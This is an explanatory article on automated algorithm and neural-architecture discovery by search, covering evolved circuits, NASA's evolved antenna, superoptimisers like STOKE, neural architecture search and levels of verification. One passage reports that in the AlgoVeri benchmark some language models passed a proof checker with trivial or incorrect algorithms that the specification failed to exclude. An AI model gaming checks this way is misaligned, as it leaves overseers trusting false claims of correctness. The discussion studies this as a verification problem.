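# Automated discovery of algorithms and neural architectures by search, and what humans can verify of the results

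## What a search produces and what it means to verify it

Automated algorithm discovery uses computer search to produce algorithms, mathematical objects and neural network designs that no person worked out by hand. The computer generates many candidates, scores each one, and keeps those that score best. Researchers were evolving electronic circuits this way in the 1990s, and by 2026 they were obtaining whole programs, some with machine-checked proofs. Whoever runs a search knows how well the result scored. What else they can learn, such as whether the result is correct in every case or why it works, depends on what kind of thing it is and how it can be checked.

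### The parts of a search

*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) introduces the idea with the small problem of drawing a network of 50 points with as many connecting lines as possible, but with no triangles and no closed loops of four lines. The search space, meaning everything the search can propose, is the set of all networks on 50 points. There are 2 to the power 1,225 of them, a number with 369 digits, which is far too many to try. A simple search starts from a random network and proposes small changes, adding or removing a line. An evaluator, the automatic procedure that scores candidates, counts the lines and subtracts a penalty for each forbidden triangle or loop. The search also needs a rule for what to keep, which in this example is to accept a change if it raises the score and otherwise undo it.

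Larger systems have the same basic structure. *SkyDiscover* (2026), a software framework for such searches, has one component that assembles material from earlier attempts, one that generates new candidates, an evaluator, and a selector that picks which old candidates will guide the next round. The designer's choice of search space also matters. Instead of searching among networks, one can search among short programs that draw networks. Many elegant mathematical objects can be described in a short piece of code and most messy ones cannot, so a search among programs may avoid the messy ones. AlphaEvolve, the Google DeepMind system that Georgiev and colleagues tested, searches among programs. It uses a large language model (LLM), a network trained on text that can write and edit code, to propose the changes.

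Evolutionary search keeps a population of candidates. In each round it copies the better ones with changes, sometimes combines two of them, scores the offspring and drops the worst. Reinforcement learning treats building a candidate as a series of moves in a game, such as adding one instruction and then another. A neural network called the policy chooses the moves, the evaluator supplies a reward at the end, and training makes the moves that led to high rewards more likely. Gradient descent works where the score varies smoothly with a list of numbers. Calculus gives the direction in which to adjust each number to improve the score, and the computer adjusts all of them at once, many thousands of times. Nearly all neural networks get their internal numbers this way. A program's score doesn't vary smoothly with its text, so searches over programs mostly try changes and check the score.

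All of this depends heavily on the evaluator. In *Barbarians at the Gate*, Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) state that generating candidates and picking the best one works only if a reliable verifier exists. They argue that research on the performance of computer systems meets this condition, since one can run a candidate scheduler on typical workloads in a real system or a simulator and measure the result. Their case is good for speed and cost, but weaker where a candidate can gain speed by sacrificing correctness. *The End of Consensus Research?* (2026) concerns protocols by which several computers agree on a value even if some of them crash. In these protocols, the easiest way to cut delay is to consult fewer machines or skip a round of messages, which breaks the agreement. A search that scores only delay will therefore tend to favor fast but incorrect protocols.

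### Four kinds of product

One of the *SkyDiscover* examples yields two kinds of product. The task was to place 21 circles, without overlaps, in a rectangle of perimeter 4 so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. The search returned a Python program that outputs the 21 circles when run.

The list of circles is a construction, meaning a mathematical object whose required property anyone can check directly. Each circle is given by two coordinates and a radius. Checking them means testing 210 pairs for overlap, measuring a rectangle and adding 21 radii. The sum is 2.36583237, just ahead of AlphaEvolve's 2.36583213. The Python program is longer. It lays out starting patterns, pushes overlapping circles apart as if they were springy, and passes the most promising layouts to a standard numerical optimiser. A skilled person can follow these steps, so this is a readable program, but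 nobody has to follow them to trust the circles.

A configuration is a choice of parts and settings, such as a network with twelve layers, filters three pixels wide and a particular learning rate. It specifies what to build but not how the network will behave once trained, so people judge a configuration by training the network and measuring how it performs. Weights are the numbers inside the trained network, such as the millions of numbers a photo application uses to separate cats from dogs. A person can print out every weight and still not understand how the network works. Weights are the standard example of an opaque product, whose behaviour people can observe but not follow step by step.

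*Automated near-term quantum algorithm discovery for molecular ground states* (2026) presents LLM-driven search as having an advantage over classical reinforcement learning because it outputs explicit programs that experts can inspect, rather than a policy network. The contrast is accurate, but code is not always readable in practice. Georgiev and colleagues found that the search routines AlphaEvolve evolved for them were hard to interpret even when the constructions were not. In their survey *Large Language Models as Optimizers*, Peran, Hobor and colleagues (2026) rate the algorithms that LLMs discover as readable and moderately easy to audit, but without any formal guarantee.

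### From tests to proofs

The weakest and most common check is to run the product on sample inputs and compare the results with known answers. Testing can find faults, but it cannot show that none are left. For example, Intel sold a version of its Pentium chip with an error in its division hardware because testing had missed an incomplete lookup table.

If there are few possible inputs, one can try them all. A circuit with three on-off inputs has only eight cases to check, but checking every case for a circuit with 64 inputs would take about 585 years at a billion cases per second. Exhaustive checking is as conclusive as a proof for the cases it covers, but most products of interest accept far too many inputs for it.

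Some results take much less work to confirm than to find. Finding the factors of 8,616,460,799 by trial division means testing more than eight thousand primes before reaching one that divides it, but checking the answer, 89,681 times 96,079, takes one multiplication. The check is the same whether the factors came from a theorem, a lucky guess or a machine that nobody understands.

A certificate brings the same convenience to other problems. It is extra data, delivered with a result, that lets a simple procedure confirm the result without repeating the work. *Certifying Algorithms* (McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues, 2010) illustrates this with the greatest common divisor. Suppose a program reports that the largest whole number dividing both 84 and 30 is 6. The user can easily check that 6 divides both. To show that no larger number does, the program also supplies −1 and 3, which satisfy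 −1 × 84 + 3 × 30 = 6. Any number that divides both 84 and 30 must divide the left-hand side, so it must also divide 6 and cannot exceed it. The user needs to follow this argument, but doesn't need to know how the program found −1 and 3 or why such a pair always exists.

Two of the paper's authors turned to certificates after a programming error in their software library, LEDA. The library had a routine for deciding whether a network is planar, meaning that it can be drawn without crossing lines. The published algorithm was correct, but in 1993 a researcher sent them a network that the routine had declared non-planar, together with a planar drawing of it. They took some days to find the error, and then rebuilt the routine so that it returned a justification with every answer, an embedding for a "yes" and a forbidden sub-network for a "no".

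Some claims have no certificate that anyone knows how to produce. Suppose someone claims to have found the shortest route for a delivery van with 50 stops. Adding up the route's length is easy, but no known general method for confirming that no shorter route exists is reliably easier than solving the problem from scratch. Similarly, arithmetic can confirm the sum of the radii in the circle packing, but not that a better packing is impossible. Georgiev and colleagues state explicitly that AlphaEvolve is a tool for finding good examples, not for proving limits on all possible examples. Some claims of optimality can be verified, though. For the problem of pairing off as many points of a network as possible along its lines, McConnell and colleagues describe a labelling of the points from which a user can compute an upper limit on the number of pairs. A pairing that reaches this limit is optimal.

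A certificate shows that one answer is correct. Showing this for every answer a program could give requires a formal proof, written so that a small program called a proof checker can confirm each step. Lean is currently the best-known checker. The proof establishes that the product meets a specification, which is an exact statement of what it must do. *NOVA* (2026) states that a checker mechanically excludes false positives relative to the formal specification, which experiments and simulations cannot do.

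A program can be proved correct relative to a specification that fails to rule out wrong answers. If a specification of sorting requires only that the output be in order, a program can meet it by returning an empty list. In *AlgoVeri* (2026), a benchmark on which LLMs write classical algorithms together with proofs, some models got past the checker with trivial or incorrect algorithms that the specification failed to exclude. Optimisation software has a related weakness. Peran and colleagues report a test in which the model DeepSeek-V3.2 translated problems with several interacting constraints into mathematics for a solver, a program that can certify the best solution to the problem it is given. The solver could handle 91.1% of the translations, but only 0.5% of them expressed the problem that the user had posed. Even with a perfect specification, a proof about source code does not cover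 errors in the compiler or the processor, which have to be verified separately.

Reports of machine discoveries tend to blur these levels. Guo, Mo and colleagues (2026) argue in *EPOCH* that benchmark improvements, finite certificates and general theorems are too easily conflated. They built a search system that states the scope of each result and records some candidates as unresolved. This is sensible, and readers can do the same without the software by asking which cases a check covered.

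### Correct, explained, predictable

People can verify that a result is correct without knowing why it works, and a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture from July 2026 illustrates this. The conjecture, which dates from 1939, is that a polynomial map that can be undone near every point can be undone everywhere. Work with the AI model Claude Fable led to a counterexample in three dimensions, made up of three polynomials. One calculation shows that a quantity called the Jacobian determinant equals −2 everywhere, so the map meets the conjecture's condition. Substitution shows that the map sends the three points (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) to the same point, (−1/4, 0, 0), so it has no inverse. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, confirmed this in the proof checker Isabelle and extended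 it to every finite dimension above three. They make no claim about two dimensions, where the conjecture remains open.

The counterexample was confirmed almost at once, and gaps in the explanation of why it works don't cast doubt on it. *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), a post by the mathematician Terence Tao on his blog What's new, counts 1,299 coefficients that have to cancel for the determinant to be constant. Tao thought it highly unlikely that brute force would find such a map. He then rebuilt it from a familiar operation, multiplying a linear polynomial by a quadratic one to get a cubic. A typical cubic has three linear factors, and any of them can serve as the linear polynomial, which is why three points have the same image. Tao can still justify one step only by calculation, and has no fully satisfactory geometric reason for it. *Jacobian Conjecture*,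 by Zepeda-Rodriguez, Kreinovich and Nguyen, takes another route and explains which combinations of variables appear in the formula, but not their coefficients.

How a product will behave on inputs that nobody has tried is a separate question, and often the most important one for programs without a proof. *The Price of an Explanation* (Duéñez-Guzmán, Dueñez and colleagues, 2026) measured how far success on examples carries over to new inputs. It used ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles in which the solver must work out a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids and apply it to a new grid. Gemini 3.5 Flash wrote programs to solve the puzzles, and an evolutionary search refined some of them. This produced a program that reproduced every example for 106 of the 120 puzzles. On at least 38 of those 106, the submitted program got the new grid wrong because its rule fitted the examples but was not the intended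 one. Checking the examples was still useful, since programs that failed them almost never got the new grid right.

When the researchers asked the same model for only the finished grid, with no program to check, it solved 93 puzzles, compared with 68 for the best program-writing method. The answers that nobody could check in advance were therefore right more often, although the grid-only method had a somewhat larger budget of model calls and this is one model on one benchmark.

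Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice proved in his 1951 dissertation, rules out a general procedure that always decides whether an arbitrary program's behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. People can still prove the property for a particular program, accept only programs that come with a proof or have a restricted form, or use a tool that sometimes returns no verdict.

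### Why the bitter lesson raises the stakes

In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), the computer scientist Richard Sutton argued from seventy years of AI research that general methods that exploit computation ultimately work best, by a large margin, because computation keeps getting cheaper. He observed that researchers repeatedly built their own understanding of a problem into their systems. This helped in the short term and was satisfying, but progress then levelled off, and the breakthrough came from an opposing approach that scaled up search and learning. His examples are chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. He allowed that human knowledge and computation need not conflict in principle, but thought they tend to in practice. He recommended building in only the methods by which a system can find and capture the world's complexity, and not our own discoveries, so that AI agents "can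 discover like we can".

The essay is about capability, but it bears directly on verification, which it does not discuss. An engineer who designs an algorithm by hand usually has a reason for each step before running it, and those reasons are a first, fallible argument that the algorithm is correct. If search and learning produce the strongest results, people will increasingly receive results without such an argument and will have to establish afterwards what a designer would have known beforehand. People disagree about what this implies for human control over AI systems, but it at least shifts the need for human knowledge from the product to the evaluator and the specification, where any mistake carries over into whatever the search returns.

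## Evolved circuits and machine-found code before deep learning, 1987 to 2015

Before deep learning, some researchers used computer search to evolve hardware whose workings they could not fully explain. Others used it to find short pieces of machine code, which they checked against an exact specification.

### A circuit tied to its chip

In 1996 Adrian Thompson of the University of Sussex evolved a circuit on a field-programmable gate array, a chip whose wiring and functions a computer sets by writing bits into its memory. The circuit had to distinguish a 1 kHz square wave from a 10 kHz one, holding its output at 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. A clock would have made this easy, but Thompson allowed no clock and no parts outside the chip. Each cell of the chip responds within a few nanoseconds, and the waves are about a hundred thousand times slower. Thompson (1997) reports in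 *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* that many people thought the task impossible.

The search used 100 of the chip's 4,096 cells, and an 1,800-bit string described each candidate circuit. Thompson began with 50 random strings. A computer loaded each one onto the real chip, played ten half-second bursts of the two tones in random order, and measured the average output voltage during each burst. The score was essentially the difference between the averages for the two tones. The best string passed unchanged into the next generation, and the other 49 came from higher-ranking parents, with an average of 2.7 random bit changes each.

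An earlier scoring formula failed because it checked only whether the output counted as a logical 0 or 1, which gave no credit for small improvements. Thompson also had to calibrate the later formula so that circuits that passed the input straight through to the output scored zero, because otherwise the search got stuck on them.

None of the first 50 circuits could do the task. After 220 generations the best one was mostly copying its input. By generation 1,400 its output was usually high for one tone and low for the other, and by generation 3,500 it looked perfect on an oscilloscope. The last stray spikes disappeared around generation 4,100, and Thompson took the best circuit of generation 5,000 as the final one. The run lasted two to three weeks.

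To find out which cells mattered, Thompson fixed the outputs of randomly chosen cells at constant values and kept each change that did no harm. This left 32 cells. Some of them had no wired path to the output, yet fixing their values made the circuit worse. Fixing those in the top left corner did only slight damage, such as an occasional stray pulse. One cell in the bottom right corner was essential, even though nothing used its result. Thompson suspected that these cells affected their neighbours through the power supply wiring or by electromagnetic coupling. Digital designers treat such cells as logic gates and ignore these effects, but the evaluator scored only the output voltage, so the search could use any physical behaviour of the silicon.

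The circuit worked across the roughly 10 °C temperature range in which it had evolved. When Thompson warmed the chip to 43 °C with a light bulb, or cooled it to 23.5 °C by opening the laboratory windows, the output for one of the tones became unsteady. Moving the circuit to another part of the same chip lowered its score by about 7%, but another 100 generations of evolution restored perfect performance. Its performance also fell on a second chip of the same model. Thompson proposed scoring each candidate on about ten chips at different temperatures and supply voltages, but noted that no such test could cover every combination of conditions.

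In a later analysis, Thompson explained much of the circuit but not how it measures the length of a pulse. While the input voltage is high, all the feedback loops settle and the whole circuit becomes inactive. When the input drops, the circuit reaches its answer within 200 nanoseconds. That answer depends on how long the input was high, which is 500 microseconds for the low tone and 50 for the high one, so something must preserve the length of the pulse while the circuit is inactive. Power consumption stayed at its idle level during the pulse, and a detector built to catch very brief signals found none. A simulation of the circuit didn't work, and neither did a copy built from separate chips. The best guess was that some stray capacitance slowly charged or discharged, but nobody could identify it.

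The analysis did explain how the rest of the circuit turns this small difference into a steady output. It also explained the puzzling cells, which lie on or next to paths where signal timing is critical. Thompson still didn't know how the circuit measured time, but the analysis showed that it returns to the same logic state every time the input goes high, so he could largely rule out a fault that builds up slowly over months.

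### An antenna accepted by measurement

NASA's Space Technology 5 (ST5) mission used three satellites of about 25 kilograms each to measure how solar activity affects the Earth's magnetic surroundings. Their antennas had to send and receive at two set frequencies, with a minimum signal strength, or gain, over a wide range of directions. Linden, Hornby and colleagues describe how a team led from NASA's Ames Research Center evolved antennas to meet these requirements.

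Each candidate was a small set of building instructions, such as adding a length of wire in the current direction or turning by a given angle. Simulation software estimated how the resulting antenna would radiate. For the final design, the search minimized the product of three penalties: one for a poor electrical match at the two frequencies, one for gain below the target, and one for gain that varied too much around the antenna. SpaceNews reported that for the first design, 80 personal computers examined millions of candidates in about 10 hours.

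That first design had four identical arms. While it was being tested for flight, the mission moved to a lower orbit, and the antenna also had to work straight overhead. A symmetrical four-armed antenna has no signal in that direction. The team switched to a single arm, left out branches because branching wires had proved hard to build precisely, and changed the scoring to match. The new search produced a wire that looked like a bent paperclip. *Computer-Automated Evolution of Spacecraft X-Band Antennas*, a NASA document, records that the team designed, built and tested two new prototype antennas within a month of the change. The mission approved one of them, and it flew on March 22, 2006 as the first computer-evolved hardware in space.

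The approval was based on measurements in a test chamber at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center, where the team confirmed that the new antenna met the requirements. They didn't have to explain why the wire bends where it does. The simulator could score the candidates because the radiation from a wire of any given shape can be calculated from physics, but that calculation doesn't show why an engineer should have drawn this particular shape. Measurement also suited the antenna better than it suited Thompson's circuit. The antenna's requirements specified two frequencies and a range of angles, so a chamber test could cover most of what it had to do.

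The antenna also compared well with a conventional one that a contractor had designed by hand. On a mock-up of the satellite, which carries one antenna on top and one underneath, Linden and colleagues measured an efficiency of 38% with two conventional antennas, 80% with one of each kind and 93% with two evolved ones. The evolved design took about three person-months, compared with five for the conventional one. In their 2004 award entry, Lohn, Hornby and Linden stated that the contractor's design had not met the mission requirements, although in their abstract they described the two designs as comparable in performance. Each satellite flew with only one evolved antenna. Victor Sank, who was responsible for the mission's communications, said in Microwave Journal that the mission team would have specified evolved antennas in all six positions if it had known about them.

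### The shortest program

Superoptimisation is the search for the shortest or fastest machine code that produces the same outputs as a given routine from the same inputs. The original routine therefore serves as the specification. Ordinary compilers, which translate source code into machine code, improve their output by applying rules, and the result is usually good but seldom the best possible.

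Massalin's *Superoptimizer* (1987) describes a program that takes a routine and tries every sequence of one instruction from a chosen set, then every sequence of two, and so on, until one matches the original. One example was the sign function, which returns 1 for a positive number, −1 for a negative number and 0 for zero. A compiler needed nine instructions for it, and clever programmers could write it in six. The program found a four-instruction version without the comparisons and jumps that a programmer would normally use.

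The four instructions use two registers, which are storage slots in the processor, and the carry flag, a single bit that records overflow from arithmetic. The number x starts in register A, and register B can start with any value.

| Instruction | x negative | x zero | x positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double A, which moves its sign bit into the carry | carry = 1 | carry = 0 | carry = 0 |
| Subtract B and the carry from B | B = −1 | B = 0 | B = 0 |
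| Negate A, which sets the carry unless x was zero | carry = 1 | carry = 0 | carry = 1 |
| Double B and add the carry | B = −1 | B = 0 | B = 1 |

Anyone who follows the table has checked the program for every possible input and also knows why it works. Another program converts a two-digit decimal number into ordinary binary. The number is stored as 16H + L, where H is the first digit and L is the second. The code isolates 16H, divides it by 8 to get 2H, and subtracts that from the stored number three times. Massalin later worked out that this gives the right answer because 16H + L − 6H equals 10H + L.

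Checking candidates limited the speed of the search. The first version compared complete logical descriptions of the candidate and the original program, which was conclusive but handled only about 40 programs per second and could not get beyond three instructions. Massalin replaced this with a test on sample inputs, which handled 50,000 programs per second. For the sign function, the samples were −1000, 0 and 456, followed by every number from −1024 to 1024. These are only about two thousand of the 4.3 billion possible inputs, but almost every wrong program fails on the first or second. Massalin then inspected the programs that passed by hand and had yet to find an incorrect one. Even so, the number of possible instruction sequences grows exponentially with length, and a 12-instruction program took several hours.

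### STOKE: random search with a logical check

A research group at Stanford later combined fast tests with automatic proof. Its first system, as described by the computer scientist John Regehr, stored short replacements in a database, using tests to throw out bad candidates and a logic solver to verify the rest. In *Stochastic Superoptimization*, Schkufza, Sharma and Aiken (2012) kept both steps but gave up exhaustive search. Their system, STOKE, makes random changes to a program, which lets it explore much longer sequences and several hundred kinds of instruction.

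The user supplies a routine without loops. STOKE runs it on random inputs and records the results as 32 test cases. A candidate is a list of 50 slots, each holding one instruction or nothing. At each step STOKE randomly replaces an instruction's operation, replaces one of the values or registers that the instruction uses, swaps two instructions, or replaces a whole instruction, possibly with an empty slot.

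It then computes the cost of the new candidate, which has two parts:

cost = error + estimated running time

The error is the number of incorrect output bits, summed over the test cases, plus penalties for faults such as reading forbidden memory. Counting bits gives credit to programs that are almost right. A correct value in the wrong register adds only a small penalty. Without this rule, the search did little better than random guessing on one of the main examples. The time estimate is the sum of the instructions' typical delays, because running each candidate often enough to time it would take too long.

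STOKE always accepts a change that lowers the cost. If the cost rises by an amount d, it accepts the change with probability exp(−0.1d), which is about 37% for a rise of 10 and less than 1% for a rise of 50. Accepting some bad changes lets the search leave a program that no single change can improve. STOKE draws the random number for this decision before testing a candidate. That number sets the highest acceptable cost, so STOKE can stop testing as soon as the candidate exceeds it.

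An early version started from the compiler's unoptimised code and produced programs as good as a good compiler's, but rarely as good as an expert's. The best programs often use a different method, and a search that moves in small steps would have to build the new method alongside the old one while the program's score kept getting worse. Schkufza and colleagues therefore split the search into two phases. The first starts from random instructions, ignores speed and looks for any correct program. The second starts from the original routine and the correct programs from the first phase, and tries to make them faster. Each phase ran for 30 minutes on a cluster of 40 machines.

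A candidate could pass all 32 tests and still be wrong, so STOKE translated it and the original program into logical formulas. A solver called STP then looked for a starting state of the registers and memory that would make their results differ. If STP found one, STOKE added it as a test case and continued searching. If STP proved that none existed, the programs were equivalent for every input. STP could make fewer than 100 such comparisons per second, while STOKE could run almost 500,000 tests per second, so STOKE used STP only on candidates that had passed every test.

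The proof relies on a simplified model of the processor. STOKE assumes that programs address the stack, a region of memory, only in a simple way. It also treats 64-bit multiplication and division as unknown operations that always give the same output for the same input, because STP could not handle the real ones. A later version added a few special rules for these operations, and a mistake in any of them would undermine the proof.

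The best-known result is a multiplication routine from OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. STOKE reduced 116 lines of unoptimised code to 11 instructions, which ran 1.6 times as fast as the output of the compiler gcc at its highest standard setting and slightly faster than the library's handwritten version. Gcc had built one large multiplication out of four smaller ones, and STOKE found a single processor instruction that does the large multiplication directly. On a set of 25 small bit-manipulation puzzles, the first phase failed on three, including rounding a number up to the next power of two. The correct answer to that puzzle has only one 1 bit, so a program that always returns zero is wrong by one bit, and the search wrongly favours it. In a loop that doubled every number in a list, STOKE could improve only the code inside the loop, and gcc's version was faster.

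### Different guarantees

Massalin's search could guarantee that a correct program was the shortest possible with the chosen instructions, because it tried every shorter sequence and its tests never rejected a correct program. However, a person had to confirm that the program was correct. Schkufza and colleagues, the group behind STOKE, could prove that their multiplication routine was correct. They believed that it was also the fastest possible, but they could not show this because their random search skipped most programs. AlphaDev, Google DeepMind's 2023 system, later used reinforcement learning for the same kind of search.

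How easily people can inspect a search result is a poor guide to how much they can verify about it. The ST5 antenna is a single visible piece of wire, but its makers could justify it only by simulation and measurement. STOKE's code can be just as puzzling, but a proof about it also covers inputs that nobody has tested. When the Stanford group extended STOKE to calculations with fractional numbers, it produced routines up to six times as fast as Intel's handwritten ones by giving up some precision. Solvers could not verify most of these routines, so the group fell back on a second random search for the inputs that produced the largest errors.

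## Neural architecture search: machine-designed networks and how their gains were checked, from 2016

From 2016, researchers used large-scale search to design neural networks, scoring each candidate by its measured accuracy. A network's architecture specifies the operations it applies, the size of each layer and the connections between layers. Training then sets the weights. Machine-designed networks soon matched the best hand-designed ones, but later tests showed that most of the improvement came from the search space and the training recipe, both of which people had designed.

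### Writing a network as a code

The early searches were mostly for image-recognition networks. The basic operation in these networks is a convolution, in which a small filter, such as a 3-by-3 grid of weights, slides over the image and produces one number at each position. Five numbers can describe a layer of such filters: the filter height, filter width, vertical step size, horizontal step size, and number of filters. A description of the whole network then lists its layers and, for each one, which earlier layers supply its input.

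Later searches usually design only a cell, a small block that the finished network repeats many times. People decide how many cells to stack and how wide to make them. In the benchmark *NAS-Bench-201* (2020), a cell has six connections, each carrying one of five operations, which gives 5⁶ = 15,625 combinations. Many of these produce the same network, so only 6,466 are distinct.

### A controller trained by reward

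Zoph and Le (2016), in *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning*, used a small neural network, the controller, to write architectures one number at a time. For each layer it might choose a filter height from 1, 3, 5 and 7, and then a number of filters from 24, 36, 48 and 64. A computer built the resulting network and trained it on 45,000 images from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten categories. It then measured accuracy on 5,000 images held back from training, and the cube of that accuracy was the reward R. The controller's own weights changed according to this rule:

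change ∝ (R − b) × gradient of log P(architecture)

Here P is the probability the controller assigned to the choices it made, and b is a running average of earlier results, so choices that lead to above-average results become more likely.

The search trained 12,800 networks, 800 at a time on 800 graphics processors (GPUs). According to the survey *Neural Architecture Search* (2023), this took two weeks. The best network had 39 layers and misclassified 4.47% of the test images, while a leading hand-designed network, DenseNet, misclassified 3.74%. Zoph and Le then added 40 filters to every layer themselves, which raised the number of weights from 7.1 million to 37.4 million and cut the error to 3.65%, the figure in their abstract. A newer DenseNet had already reached 3.46%.

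People therefore contributed a good part of the headline result. Zoph and Le also tested how much the connections chosen by the search mattered in a smaller, 15-layer design with an error of 5.50%. Removing all its skip connections, which carry a layer's output past the next layer, raised the error to 7.97%. Connecting every layer to every other gave 5.56%. Skip connections thus mattered a great deal, but the pattern chosen by the search was hardly better than simply connecting all the layers.

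The same method produced a recurrent cell, a component for processing text word by word. Zoph and Le put it into GNMT, a Google framework for machine translation, and changed nothing else except what was needed to keep the amount of computation the same. The system's BLEU score, a standard measure of translation quality, rose by 0.5 points. They called the improvement "not huge" but encouraging, because others had tuned the framework for a different cell.

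### Evolution with an age limit

Real, Aggarwal and colleagues (2018), in *Regularized Evolution for Image Classifier Architecture Search*, replaced the controller with random changes and selection. They searched for two kinds of cell in a search space from earlier reinforcement learning work at Google. Each cell combines pairs of earlier results five times, and each member of a pair passes through one of eight operations, such as convolution or averaging neighbouring values.

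The population holds 100 trained networks. In each cycle the program draws 25 of them at random and copies the most accurate. It usually makes one change to the copy, either swapping an operation or taking an input from a different point in the cell. It trains the new network from scratch, adds it to the population and removes the oldest member rather than the least accurate.

Real and colleagues suggest that removing the oldest designs helps because training is partly random. A mediocre design sometimes gets a lucky score, and it would keep producing offspring if high scorers could stay indefinitely. With an age limit, a design survives only if its copies keep scoring well when retrained. The age limit improved the search in an artificial problem where noisy scores were the only difficulty.

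Real and colleagues ran evolution, reinforcement learning and random search five times each with the same training code. Each run trained 20,000 networks on 450 GPUs for about seven days. Evolution improved fastest at the start and finished about level with reinforcement learning, and both beat random search. The best evolved design, AmoebaNet-A, had a CIFAR-10 error of 3.34%, compared with 3.41% for NASNet-A, which reinforcement learning had found earlier. On ImageNet, a set of 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 categories, AmoebaNet-A reached 82.8% accuracy, compared with 82.7% for NASNet-A at roughly the same size and 81.5% for the best hand-designed network in the comparison. The researchers then enlarged AmoebaNet-A to 469 million weights, and it reached a record 83.9%.

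The search's final populations had unusually many connections into the output of each cell. Real and colleagues trained networks with different numbers of these connections and confirmed that accuracy rose as the number increased.

### DARTS and the blended operation

Liu, Simonyan and Yang (2018), in *DARTS*, avoided training thousands of separate networks. At each connection, DARTS runs all the candidate operations at once and blends their outputs. Each operation o has an adjustable number α, and its share of the blend is given by a formula called softmax:

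share of o = exp(α_o) / sum of exp(α) over all the candidates

The shares are positive and add up to 1. They vary smoothly with α, so gradient descent can adjust them. The search then has a two-level objective:

choose α to minimise L_val(w*(α), α), where w*(α) is the w that minimises L_train(w, α)

The w are ordinary weights, and L_train and L_val are the errors on two separate halves of the training images. The goal is to find the blend with the lowest error on the second half after training its weights on the first.

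A connection with an input of 1 and three candidate operations shows how this works. The first operation multiplies by a weight that is currently 3, the second passes the input through unchanged, and the third outputs zero, which amounts to no connection. All three α start at 0, so each operation has a share of one third and the blend is (3 + 1 + 0)/3 = 1.33. Suppose that the correct output for a validation example is 3, and that the loss is the squared difference. The slope of the loss for each α is then

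2 × (blend − 3) × share × (operation's output − blend)

This gives −1.85, 0.37 and 1.48. Moving each α against its slope, by half the slope's size, has the following effect:

| Operation | Output | α after the step | Share before | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiply by 3 | 3 | 0.93 | 33% | 66% |
| Pass through | 1 | −0.19 | 33% | 22% |
| Zero | 0 | −0.74 | 33% | 12% |

The blend rises to 2.19, closer to the target. DARTS next adjusts the multiplying weight on a training example, then α again, and so on. Finding the best weights for each new α would take a full training run, so DARTS uses an estimate. In the example, it treats the current weights as the best ones. In the more accurate version, it first estimates what the weights would be after one more training step, which lowered the CIFAR-10 error from 3.00% to 2.76%. Keeping the two halves of the data apart also lowered the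 error, which was 3.56% when Liu and colleagues fitted α and the weights together on all the images.

At the end of the search, DARTS keeps only the strongest operations, ignoring the zero operation, and trains the new network from scratch. If three operations had ended with shares of 40%, 35% and 25%, the finished network would be quite unlike the blend that the search had scored. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this weakness.

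DARTS searched among about 10¹⁸ architectures in four GPU-days, while AmoebaNet's search took 3,150 GPU-days. As a baseline, Liu and colleagues trained 24 random architectures from the same space, and the best of them had an error of 3.29%.

### How much the search contributed

Comparisons between papers can mislead because the training recipes differ. NASNet-A, with 3.3 million weights, had an error of 3.41% in one published test and 2.65% in another that used cutout, which blanks out part of each training image. The 0.76-point difference is larger than most gaps between search methods.

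Li and Talwalkar (2019), in *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search*, objected that earlier papers had given random search too small a budget. They gave it about as much computing time as DARTS. One version, which stopped training poor candidates early, tried over 700 architectures and reached an average error of 3.03%. The other trained one set of weights shared by all candidates, so scoring each took less than a minute, and it reached 2.85%. Their own run of DARTS reached 2.78%. Repeated runs of the shared-weight random search ranged from 2.85% to 3.00%, so DARTS had at most a small lead.

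Li and Talwalkar also found that short training runs gave unreliable rankings. Of four cells from separate DARTS runs, the best after 100 passes through the data was the worst after 600. They then examined 12 papers on new search methods from leading conferences and found none that could be reproduced exactly, because code, random seeds or records of tuning were missing.

Yang, Esperança and Carlucci (2019), in *NAS evaluation is frustratingly hard*, isolated the contribution of the search. For each of eight methods, on each of five image datasets, they trained eight architectures that the method had found and eight drawn at random from the same space, all with the same recipe. In 13 of the 40 comparisons, the networks found by search were worse on average than the random ones. On CIFAR-10, the largest advantage for any method was 0.69 percentage points.

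Next they kept the architectures fixed and varied the training recipe. Eight random networks from the DARTS space gained more than 3 percentage points in accuracy between the simplest recipe and the most elaborate, which included cutout, longer training and wider layers. With the best recipe, one of these random networks reached 98.15%, only 0.25 points below the best published result.

The search space itself accounts for much of the rest, because human choices about how to arrange and stack the cells made almost every candidate network good. Yang and colleagues trained 214 random networks from the DARTS space, and their accuracies ranged from 96.18% to 97.56%, with an average of 97.03%. DARTS's published error of 2.76%, or 97.24% accuracy, is within one standard deviation of that average. When they replaced the list of operations with a deliberately cruder one, average accuracy fell by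 only 0.18 points.

This evidence is strong for image classifiers built from cells, but it doesn't show that search is useless. Any search can gain little in a narrow space full of good designs, and Yang and colleagues recommended wider spaces that also contain bad ones.

### Tables of every network

Ying, Klein and colleagues (2019) trained every design in a small search space and published the results as a table in *NAS-Bench-101*. A cell could have at most seven nodes and nine connections, with three possible operations, which gave about 423,000 designs. They trained each one on CIFAR-10 three times at each of four training lengths, for a total of over five million runs. Researchers can now look up a design's accuracy in milliseconds instead of training it, and can see how far a search ended from the best design in the table.

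The table identifies the best design only for one space, one set of images and one training recipe, and it can't separate designs whose results differ by less than the random variation between runs. *DAS* (2022) points out that the space differs considerably from those researchers normally search, and that the best network in it is much less accurate than the ones published searches have found.

### Language models as designers

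More recent systems have an LLM write the architecture directly as program code, which removes the fixed list of operations. ASI-ARCH, released in July 2025, did this for linear attention. A standard transformer, the kind of network behind most LLMs, compares each word with all the earlier ones, so computation grows with the square of the text's length. Linear attention keeps a memory of fixed size, so computation grows in proportion to the length.

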